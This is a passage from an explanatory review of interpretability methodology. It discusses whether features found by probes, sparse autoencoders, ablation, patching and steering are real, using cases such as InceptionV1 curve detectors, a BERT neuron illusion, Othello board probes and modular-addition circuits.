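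*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) recommends a null model for agreement in a different setting, explaining how audio classifiers detect disease in poultry. Constant background noise in the recordings could influence every model and show up in every explanation, making the consensus look strong. The paper points out that most measures of agreement record how similar the explanations are without testing whether they are more similar than expected by chance.

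### Agreement without "true" features

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a feature is either there or not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a view of this kind, comparing features to subatomic particles, which scientists could not see and had to posit to explain what they did see. Williams and colleagues think that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that different divisions suit different purposes, just as biologists may study cells, organs or whole ecosystems. On their view, two methods could disagree without either being wrong.

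Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers can study whether methods are consistent without assuming a "true" set of features behind the data. They apply this argument to SAEs, probes and *alignment search*, which looks for the part of a network's activity that plays the role of a variable in a hypothetical algorithm. What people can discover about something depends on how they can interact with it. If one of two iron filings is magnetised, a person can't find out which by looking at them and weighing them, but can with a magnet. Evidence about a network likewise leaves a class of explanations that researchers can't distinguish with the methods they have used so far.

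A second method helps if it can separate explanations that the first could not. Weighing the filings again on a better scale wouldn't do that, and neither would retraining an SAE with another seed if the doubt is about its loss. A probe trained on the same text also wouldn't show whether the neuron in the earlier translation example stands for "doctor" or "male".

Even if we stop assuming that a network has true features, we still need controls, because two methods could also agree consistently about patterns in a random network. But without that assumption, if an SAE and a probe return different directions for refusal, and each direction predicts refusals equally well on new prompts, there may be no fact about which one is the true feature. The researcher could keep both. To choose between them, she would need another test, such as removing each direction and comparing how the model's answers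 change.

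## Features that several methods have examined

Researchers seldom re-examine a published feature with a different method. They have done so for a few features, and these cases give some idea of how much of a first report later work tends to confirm.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The curve neurons in InceptionV1 sit in an early layer, respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

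1. Images optimised to excite the neurons reliably contain curves.
2. The photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flawed or slightly rotated curves.
3. The neurons respond to drawn curves near the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. As a photograph rotates, one neuron gradually stops responding and the neuron for the next orientation starts.
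5. The incoming weights build each neuron out of simpler curve and line detectors, in a way that a person can read as a procedure for detecting curves.
6. The outgoing weights lead to neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which use the curve neurons as one would expect.
7. A network with weights that the researchers set by hand, following the procedure they had read off, responds much like the original.

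These arguments are not independent, because the first four all rely on how a neuron responds to images, and differ in where the images come from. Many of the photographs that most excited one of the neurons were of clocks, so photographs alone could suggest a clock detector, but the tests with drawn curves rule this out. All four would still miss a trigger that is absent from the photographs, that nobody thought to draw, and that the optimisation doesn't reach.

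The weights are a different kind of evidence, because researchers can inspect a weight whether or not it affects the network's response to any test image. But interpreting the weights requires labels for the neighbouring neurons, and those labels also rest largely on optimised images and photographs. The hand-built network depends on how researchers interpreted the incoming weights. Responses to images, incoming weights and outgoing weights seem to be three partly independent lines of evidence.

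The hand-built network also tests whether the researchers' account is complete enough to work. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the hand-built neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves. They approximately match across a range of radii and orientations, so the procedure is sufficient to produce such responses. The natural neurons might do more, since Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. A copy without those weights could match the original on drawn curves but differ on other inputs.

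Olah and colleagues say that their arguments don't "fully exclude the possibility of some rare secondary case" in which the neurons respond to another kind of image. They claim only that any such images are rare or cause weaker activations.

A member of the team later checked one of the neurons by sorting more than 800 images by hand without seeing its activations. Strong activations almost always went with curves. Weak activations are far more common, and when the team weighted images by how strongly they activated the neuron, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55% of the total. The team thinks much of the remainder was labelling error, because visualizations of what had activated the neuron revealed faint curves in many of the other images. This may well be right, but it means overruling the human labels with a technique related to the one behind the first argument.

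The claim that these curve detectors exist has held up, and so has their label, with small additions. The neurons prefer different colours on the two sides of a curve, and short lines perpendicular to the curve excite them slightly. The label changed for a neuron in the next layer. It looked like a curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles, until photographs suggested that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

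### A neuron in BERT with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) first looked at the examples that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model. The questions that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. A researcher who saw only these questions could naturally have concluded that the neuron responds to song titles.

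Repeating the search on other text turned up clear but unrelated patterns for neuron 221. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four text collections. A set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

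| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The neurons did no better than random directions. Each neuron also had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections.

Patterns appear in random directions because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours with something in common, even if the direction has no meaning. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in each come from different neighbourhoods. Unusual sentences also contribute. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top places. However, the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues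 left these questions out.

Which sentences rank as a neuron's top ten depends on the collection searched. For a given neuron and pair of collections, the activation ranges of the two top-ten sets overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other, so a search of the combined text would have found only one of the two patterns.

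Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for directions with a stable meaning. They divided each collection into five groups by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, from one group to the next. Five groups can come in 5! = 120 orders, and two of these are steady trends, so chance would produce a trend for 1.7% of pairs of a neuron and a word. In single collections, 23 to 30% of pairs had one. If the collections were independent, a trend in the same direction in all four would occur by chance with probability

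2 / 120⁴ ≈ 1 in 100 million.

About 1.6% of pairs had such a trend. Two of the collections come from Wikipedia, so they aren't fully independent, but even with three collections the probability would be about 1 in 860,000. BERT therefore seems to have some directions that mean the same thing across different kinds of text. The words with the most trends were very common, such as "can", "is" and "are", and a person reading ten sentences about songs would probably not notice them.

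The description "song titles" is false for neuron 221. The claim that the neuron represents a feature at all also lost its support, since the evidence for it was no better than the evidence for a feature in a random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test whether the model uses such a feature. The evidence for the citation latent in Pythia is better, because a description of that latent predicted its activity on new snippets. But those snippets came from the same body of text as the examples used to write the description, so the test is worth repeating on another kind of text.

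### The board in a network trained on Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips those discs to the player's own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, without the rules or any description of the board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear probes, which are themselves small networks, did well. Li and colleagues concluded that the transformer represented the board nonlinearly.

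Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", for the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*).

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
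| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing each square's most likely state at each point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, and linear probes on a network with random weights reached at most 37%.

It is easy to see why the labels made such a difference. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let s be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc is then

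colour = s × m,

with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the network has a direction for m. On Black's turns, a high value along it means a black disc, and on White's turns it means a white one. Over a whole game these cancel out, and no weighted sum of s and m can replace their product. A nonlinear probe can learn to multiply them.

This account also roughly predicts the low accuracy of the linear probe for black and white. In a game of 60 moves, about 47% of squares are empty on average. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 73%, close to the linear probe's actual 75%.

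The nonlinear probe correctly showed that the layer contains the colours, but the choice of labels led to a mistake about how the network represents them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same finding for "mine" and "yours", with nearly identical accuracies, and linear probes succeeded even on a network with one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the game and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. Their method needs no labels, so the result doesn't depend on supervised probes.

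There is also good evidence that the network uses this feature. Li and colleagues had already changed the network's predictions by editing its activations in many small steps guided by the nonlinear probe. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" for one square. They then counted errors, meaning predicted moves that were illegal on the altered board and legal moves missing from the predictions. Without an intervention, the average was 2.72 errors per position. Flipping a disc with the linear direction reduced this to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older method. For removing a disc, the figures were 0.02 and 0.11.

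They also found that the board doesn't fully explain how the network picks its moves. For each position, they recorded the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right and the earliest layer from which they could read all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, they could sometimes read the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and more often towards the end. Editing the board still worked in end games, with 0.11 errors, so the network apparently uses the board together with some shortcut. Simpler cues may often be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves.

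### How small networks add with remainders

*Modular addition* is addition that wraps around. On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the hours start again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out a detailed account of how it does this. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the two inputs with identities such as

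cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right one. A single circle separates the answers poorly, since the runner-up scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. The network uses five circles with different values of w and adds up the scores.

The evidence was much stronger than for a typical feature. Activations were periodic throughout the network, and a sum of cosines at five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

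Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the *clock* and found networks that seemed to use a different one, the *pizza*. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it could only add the two inputs together before the MLP. Both algorithms place the numbers on circles, but the pizza algorithm then takes the midpoint between the two inputs' positions.

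On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction, and that of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite one, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4, and doubling the direction gives 4 each time (2 × 2 = 4, and 2 × 8 = 16, which is 4 o'clock). The MLP does the doubling. The method fails for opposite numbers, because 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the circle. The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the inputs move apart, so the score has an extra factor:

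|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. As they varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with some possible hybrids in between.

Neither the periodic activations nor the removal of frequencies could have told these algorithms apart, because both algorithms use circles and fail without them. Fit to the output scores is only a little better as a test. The extra factor in the pizza formula has an average of 2/π over all inputs, and its square has an average of 1/2, so the clock formula should account for

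(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 81%

of the variation in the scores of a pure pizza network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports exactly this figure for artificial pizza scores. The 95% that Nanda, Chan and colleagues found does favour the clock over a pure pizza, but the comparison became possible only once someone had proposed the pizza.

### Disputes over the same networks

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip and colleagues point out that Zhong and colleagues had verified the doubling step in the pizza account only by trying every input and checking the MLP's output. That is good evidence for what the MLP computes, but it doesn't explain how the MLP computes it.

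McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both. On their account, each frequency in the network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set. The circuits can still differ, and McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that follow the same plan but compile to different machine code.

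In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further and denied that the circuits differ much. They took trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one supposed clock and one supposed pizza, and examined the inputs to all the MLP neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, the shape made by adding pairs of points on a circle. Zhong and colleagues had associated this shape only with the pizza. After analyzing hundreds more networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

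This conclusion depends on their theorem's assumption that the input to each neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b. That assumption rules out the clock, which needs products of the two waves, so the evidence for the conclusion is how well real neurons fit the assumption. Most fit well, but in networks with standard attention some neurons also had a component that depends on a + b, so attention seems to do a little of the multiplying that the clock requires. The two kinds of network also remained statistically distinguishable on every measure, with a large gap on one that Zhong and colleagues had designed to distinguish them.

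The measures that classify networks as clocks or pizzas can also be misleading, because a network can apparently produce the clock's outputs without following the clock's steps. One of them, *distance irrelevance*, is close to 1 if the score of the right answer doesn't depend on a − b, as in a clock. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* score between 0.976 and 0.990, far from the pizza range. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two inputs side by side and have no attention. These have clock-like values on both of the measures that Zhong and colleagues proposed, although their first-layer neurons only add waves together.

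A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Chughtai and colleagues had extended the clock explanation to this task. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network and came to "completely different conclusions". In their account, neurons sort permutations into classes, such as those that put item 1 in fifth place, and the network combines the classes to identify the answer.

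Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both earlier accounts had missed, and proposed an explanation that includes parts of each. To test the explanations, they turned each one into a program that takes the network's weights and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Trying every input always gives the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful in this test only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation. For permutations of five items, the program based on the new explanation ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The new explanation may be incomplete for the other 55% of networks.

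Nobody has withdrawn the claim that these networks use periodic patterns at a few frequencies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" and cites Zhong and colleagues, among others. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the paper's main experiments met its criterion for circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12% of the deeper ones. The criterion was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Researchers still disagree about how to describe the algorithm, although this isn't obvious from summaries of the field. Barez and colleagues (late 2026), for example, still present the trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recovered.

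### How far the pattern generalizes

In three of these four cases, later work kept the feature but changed its description, slightly for the curve detectors, more for Othello, and more than once for modular addition. In the fourth case, the BERT neuron, later work rejected the feature altogether. These cases might suggest that a feature found by one method is usually real but that its label is less reliable.

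Four cases can't support much of a conclusion. Even if they were a random sample, three survivors out of four would be compatible with a true survival rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%. They aren't a random sample, because researchers return to features that look promising, and a latent that disappears when its discoverer changes the random seed may never be written up. The result also depends on what counts as a case. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons, and counting each one separately could easily reverse the majority.

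Whether a feature "survived" also depends partly on how the feature is defined. In the Othello network, the information about the board survived, but the linear directions for black and white did not. An early report that had named one of those directions as the network's feature for black discs would have been wrong about both the label and the direction.

The three features that held up were also easier to check than most reported features. Othello and modular addition have exact rules, so researchers could compute the correct board or sum for any input and compare it with what they found. Curves are easy to draw at any angle and size. Only the BERT neuron came from ordinary text, which has no list of right answers. In that respect, it is the most similar to a latent for Supreme Court citations or deception.

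## Whether the network uses the feature

The Othello result was convincing partly because flipping a disc in the network's activity changed its moves to fit the new board. Methods that only read activity can't provide this kind of evidence. Suppose a probe can predict from one layer of a chatbot whether it will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may represent some other concept, which both changes the activity that the probe reads and makes the chatbot refuse. The activity would then predict refusals without causing any, and reading more activity wouldn't reveal this.

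An intervention can reveal whether the network uses the feature, because the researcher sets the feature's activity and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the model's refusals change, for example, the activity at that point affects them. Joshi and colleagues caution that this shows an effect on refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention would still work on new jailbreaks.

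### What each intervention tests

Ablation tests whether a pattern is necessary. If removing the citation latent makes Pythia worse at continuing "410 U.S.", those predictions depended on that latent's direction.

Patching tests whether a pattern is *sufficient*, meaning that changing it alone makes the model produce the output it would for a different text. The researcher could run Pythia on a sentence about U.S. exports, set the latent to the value it has in a citation, and see whether the model now predicts a page number.

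In steering, a researcher pushes the network's activity along a direction, at a chosen strength, to test whether the output changes. A strong push can take the activity far outside its normal range, so the direction's effect under steering may differ from its effect on ordinary text.

A positive ablation result is easier to interpret than a negative one. Suppose two pathways, a and b, each copy an input x, and the network outputs a + b, capped at 1.

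| Input | Nothing removed | a removed | b removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the input is 1, removing either pathway alone has no effect, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both would reveal the mistake, as would testing the weaker input, where each pathway supplies half of the output. Patching would also detect the pathways, since setting a to 1 when the input is 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. Someone who ablated a latent only on the passages that activate it most would see only the equivalent of the table's first row.

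### Compensation after ablation

The pathways in this example don't react to each other's removal, but in real language models, later components often change what they do when an earlier one is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

They measured how much each layer's output directly adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. They also measured how far that score falls when they ablate the layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. In most layers the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it. In one example, after they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more than before.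 Some late MLPs normally lower the preferred word's score, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that word was ablated.

At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two effects restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that contributed 1.0 would appear to contribute only about 0.3. This model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found compensation for single attention heads and on general text, though it was imperfect and noisy, and it varied between heads.

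It is natural to picture a backup that switches on when the main component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is no switch. They asked four language models whether short statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57% of the preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied them by degrees. At a dose of λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the right answer, and fitted a line:

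contribution = own + γλ

A backup that switched on at some point would produce a step rather than a straight line. For 68 of the 81, the slope γ was reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. The slope was negative in 52 cases. For example, with own = 1 and γ = −3, a neuron would contribute −2 in normal operation, 1 at the halfway point and 4 at full reversal. On this account, the neuron already opposes the right answer in normal operation, and ablating the core neuron removes that opposition.

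The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the 81 candidates were neurons and directions that directly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they were tested on only one task. But in any ablation, setting a neuron to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt changes its activation by different amounts, and so may give different estimates of its importance. Trying several sizes of change is a better test than a single deletion.

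### Patching along a dormant direction

Compensation can make a pattern that the network uses look unimportant. Patching can go wrong in the opposite way, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a network that has three hidden units. Given an input x, the units and the output are

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃,

so the output is always x. The unit h₁ is *disconnected*, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ is *dormant*, since it could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the signal.

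To patch along a direction v of length one, a researcher measures how far each run's activity extends along v and adds the difference:

new h = h + (p′ − p)v

Here p is the value for the run she changes, and p′ is the value for the run she copies from. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the disconnected and dormant units and leaves out h₃. Patching along v from x = 5 into x = 1 adds (2, 2, 0), so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would also have given 5. The disconnected unit differs between the two runs, so patching along v also changes the dormant unit, which affects the output.

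An MLP has plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in a task about sentences with two names. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, and GPT-2 should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 relies on a signal for which name came first. They searched for the direction that best switched this signal when patched, once in an MLP that seemed to play almost no part in the task and once in the residual stream. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again.

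| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one after patching. Without the disconnected part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept most of its effect. Patching the one direction in the MLP also had a far larger effect than patching the whole MLP, which is suspicious. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion.

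Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such cases as a normal result of how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the test would reject good explanations. In the toy network, even h₃ has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed that part and patched from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

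This number depends on whether what remains of h₃ after the removal is rescaled to length one. Without rescaling, the vector is shorter than that, and patching along a shorter vector has less effect. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling and only 2.6 without it. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and the test can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one there. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test isn't generally reliable, though it can be more informative for an MLP with 768 output dimensions.

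They also object that an intervention that switches only 4.2% of answers has found nothing. The fall in preference can look large when little has changed. If the model's probability for the right name dropped from 0.505 to 0.5025, that would count as a fall of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that accounts for half of the preference matters even if it can't switch the answer alone.

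The two groups agree about GPT-2 itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, got similar figures, and concluded that the MLPs carry hardly any information about name position. Both groups would therefore have rejected a claim that the MLP direction was the network's feature for name position, Wu and colleagues because the effect was too small and the other group because they considered it an illusion.

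### When many explanations pass

Makelov and colleagues searched only for straight directions. A more flexible alignment search matches parts of a network's activity to the variables of a hypothetical algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between activity and variables can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

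The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that for any given output, each layer has some activity that can produce it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. These assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. Roughly, if a layer's activity identifies the input, a flexible enough map can look up what the algorithm would do with that input and set the layer's activity to something that produces the right answer.

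In practice, the map can work even when the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of sentence about two people, with an algorithm that checks the order of the names. Their flexible maps matched this algorithm to Pythia models with random weights, and the patched outputs were right 100% of the time. But accuracy was low on sentences with names that hadn't occurred in the maps' training, so the maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general procedure. Linear maps were more informative because their accuracy rose during Pythia's training along with the model's own performance, although it was sometimes higher than the model's.

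This is mainly a problem for methods that fit a map to the results of interventions. There is much less freedom to fit when one removes a latent that an SAE has already defined. But several explanations can pass even strict tests on very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One can build XOR in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

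The network was small enough to check exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues ran every *circuit*, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they found 536 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

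As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count but didn't remove the problem. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so we don't know how bad the problem is there. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models should explain why.

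*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why incompatible explanations can fit equally well. The first is *underspecification*, where the evidence is too weak to choose between them, as when many different probes fit the same labelled examples. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by limiting the complexity of the probe. The second is *overdetermination*, where the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour, like a and b in the earlier table. The remedy is to run more tests on the network, usually with more targeted interventions, such as removing both pathways together.

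The paper associates underspecification mainly with methods that read activity and overdetermination with methods that intervene. The flexible maps are an exception, because they rely on interventions but restricting them to linear maps removes much of the problem. Restrictions don't always help, though. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest or smallest explanation could not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that a circuit should be rejected just because it has one more neuron than another. They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, but a working explanation is not enough to show that a latent is *the* feature for something.

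### Latents that are easy to read but hard to steer with

If a latent's label described what the network uses it for, steering with the latent should usually produce the labeled concept. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested this for all 65,536 latents of an SAE trained on CLIP, a network that encodes images. They gave each latent the best-fitting label from a list of 1,197 visual concepts and scored how well the latent's activity matched the label. To measure steering, they showed a blank white image to LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images, and set the latent to a fixed value. They then asked LLaVA for one word describing the image and compared that word with the label.

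| | Steers poorly | Steers well |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to interpret** | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| **Easy to interpret** | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Of the latents that were easy to interpret, 49% also steered well, compared with 41% of the others, so a good label was only weak evidence that steering would work. A quarter of the latents steered well but were hard to interpret. They made LLaVA name something close to their label, even though the label poorly matched their activity on real images. They resemble the "reputation" latent in Gemma 2, which is easier to describe by its effect than by its input. Kulkarni and colleagues divided the latents at the average scores, so the categories are relative to the other latents, and one word about a blank image is a narrow test of steering. Other ways of steering might show a stronger relationship between how easy a latent is to interpret and how well it steers.

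*AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to select and describe the latents, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Some of the earlier poor results therefore came from choosing the wrong latents or mislabelling them, not from a lack of useful directions in the dictionary. But this approach needs supervision, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary, and its success is little evidence for a latent picked only because its description looked good.

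Average scores can also hide problems with particular features. Lee and colleagues list three common ones: intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once, the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several distinct features may appear to control the same behaviour. A steering result is therefore more convincing if it includes tests on text where the behaviour should not change.

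### What an intervention adds to a finding by one method

Suppose a researcher removed the citation latent and Pythia got worse at continuing Supreme Court citations but not sentences about U.S. exports. Suppose also that removing other latents with similar activity did not have this effect. This would be strong evidence against the possibility that the latent is left over from earlier processing and unused downstream. It would also lend some support to the label, because the damage was to the kind of text the label describes.

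But the intervention would use the same direction that the SAE returned, so an error in that direction would affect both results. Suppose the network's own direction for these citations is f, and the latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.6 with f. Steering by 10 units along the latent's direction then pushes the activity 6 units along f and 8 units at right angles to it, since 6² + 8² = 10². Those 6 units may be enough to make Pythia write citations. The experiment would then seem to confirm the latent, even though more of the push was at right angles to f than along it. This may help explain why the partly random dictionaries described earlier edited facts as well as fully trained ones.

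The two results can share other errors. If the researcher chose the latent and tested the intervention on the same set of court opinions, both results could depend on a quirk of those opinions. If she tried removing hundreds of latents and reported the clearest effect, she would need to confirm it on new text, as with the deception latent earlier.

A more independent check is to find a second direction by a different method and intervene along it too. Makelov and colleagues did this in GPT-2's residual stream. They found one direction by searching for the patch that best switched the names. They calculated the other from the network's internal workings, as the direction that most shifts the attention of three later heads from one name to the other. Patching along the calculated direction reduced the preference for the right name by 111.5%, compared with 140.7% for the direction from the search.

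For the citation latent, the researcher could train a probe on labelled citations and remove the probe's direction instead of the latent's. If both removals damaged the same predictions, the damage would be much less likely to come from an error peculiar to the SAE. If only removing the latent's direction damaged them, she would still have evidence that Pythia uses that direction, but less reason to think that it represents Supreme Court citations.

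## Whether other networks and brains have the same feature

All the tests of the citation latent described so far would use one trained network, Pythia-160M, so they can't show whether another language model would have learned the same thing. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", an idea known as *universality*. They labelled it speculative and described their own evidence for it as anecdotal.

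A network's weights start at random values, and training may preserve accidents of that start. Universality matters because such an accident is unlikely to explain a feature that several separately trained networks all have. But separately trained networks usually have a lot in common besides the feature.

### What separate networks share

Different networks often share training data. Two translation models trained on the same biased text could both have the ambiguous neuron from the earlier example, and finding it in both wouldn't show whether it represents "doctor" or "male".

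Networks also share structure that comes from their input and architecture. Heap and colleagues found a latent for the word "trainers" in a network that had never been trained. A second random network would probably yield the same latent, although neither network had learned anything.

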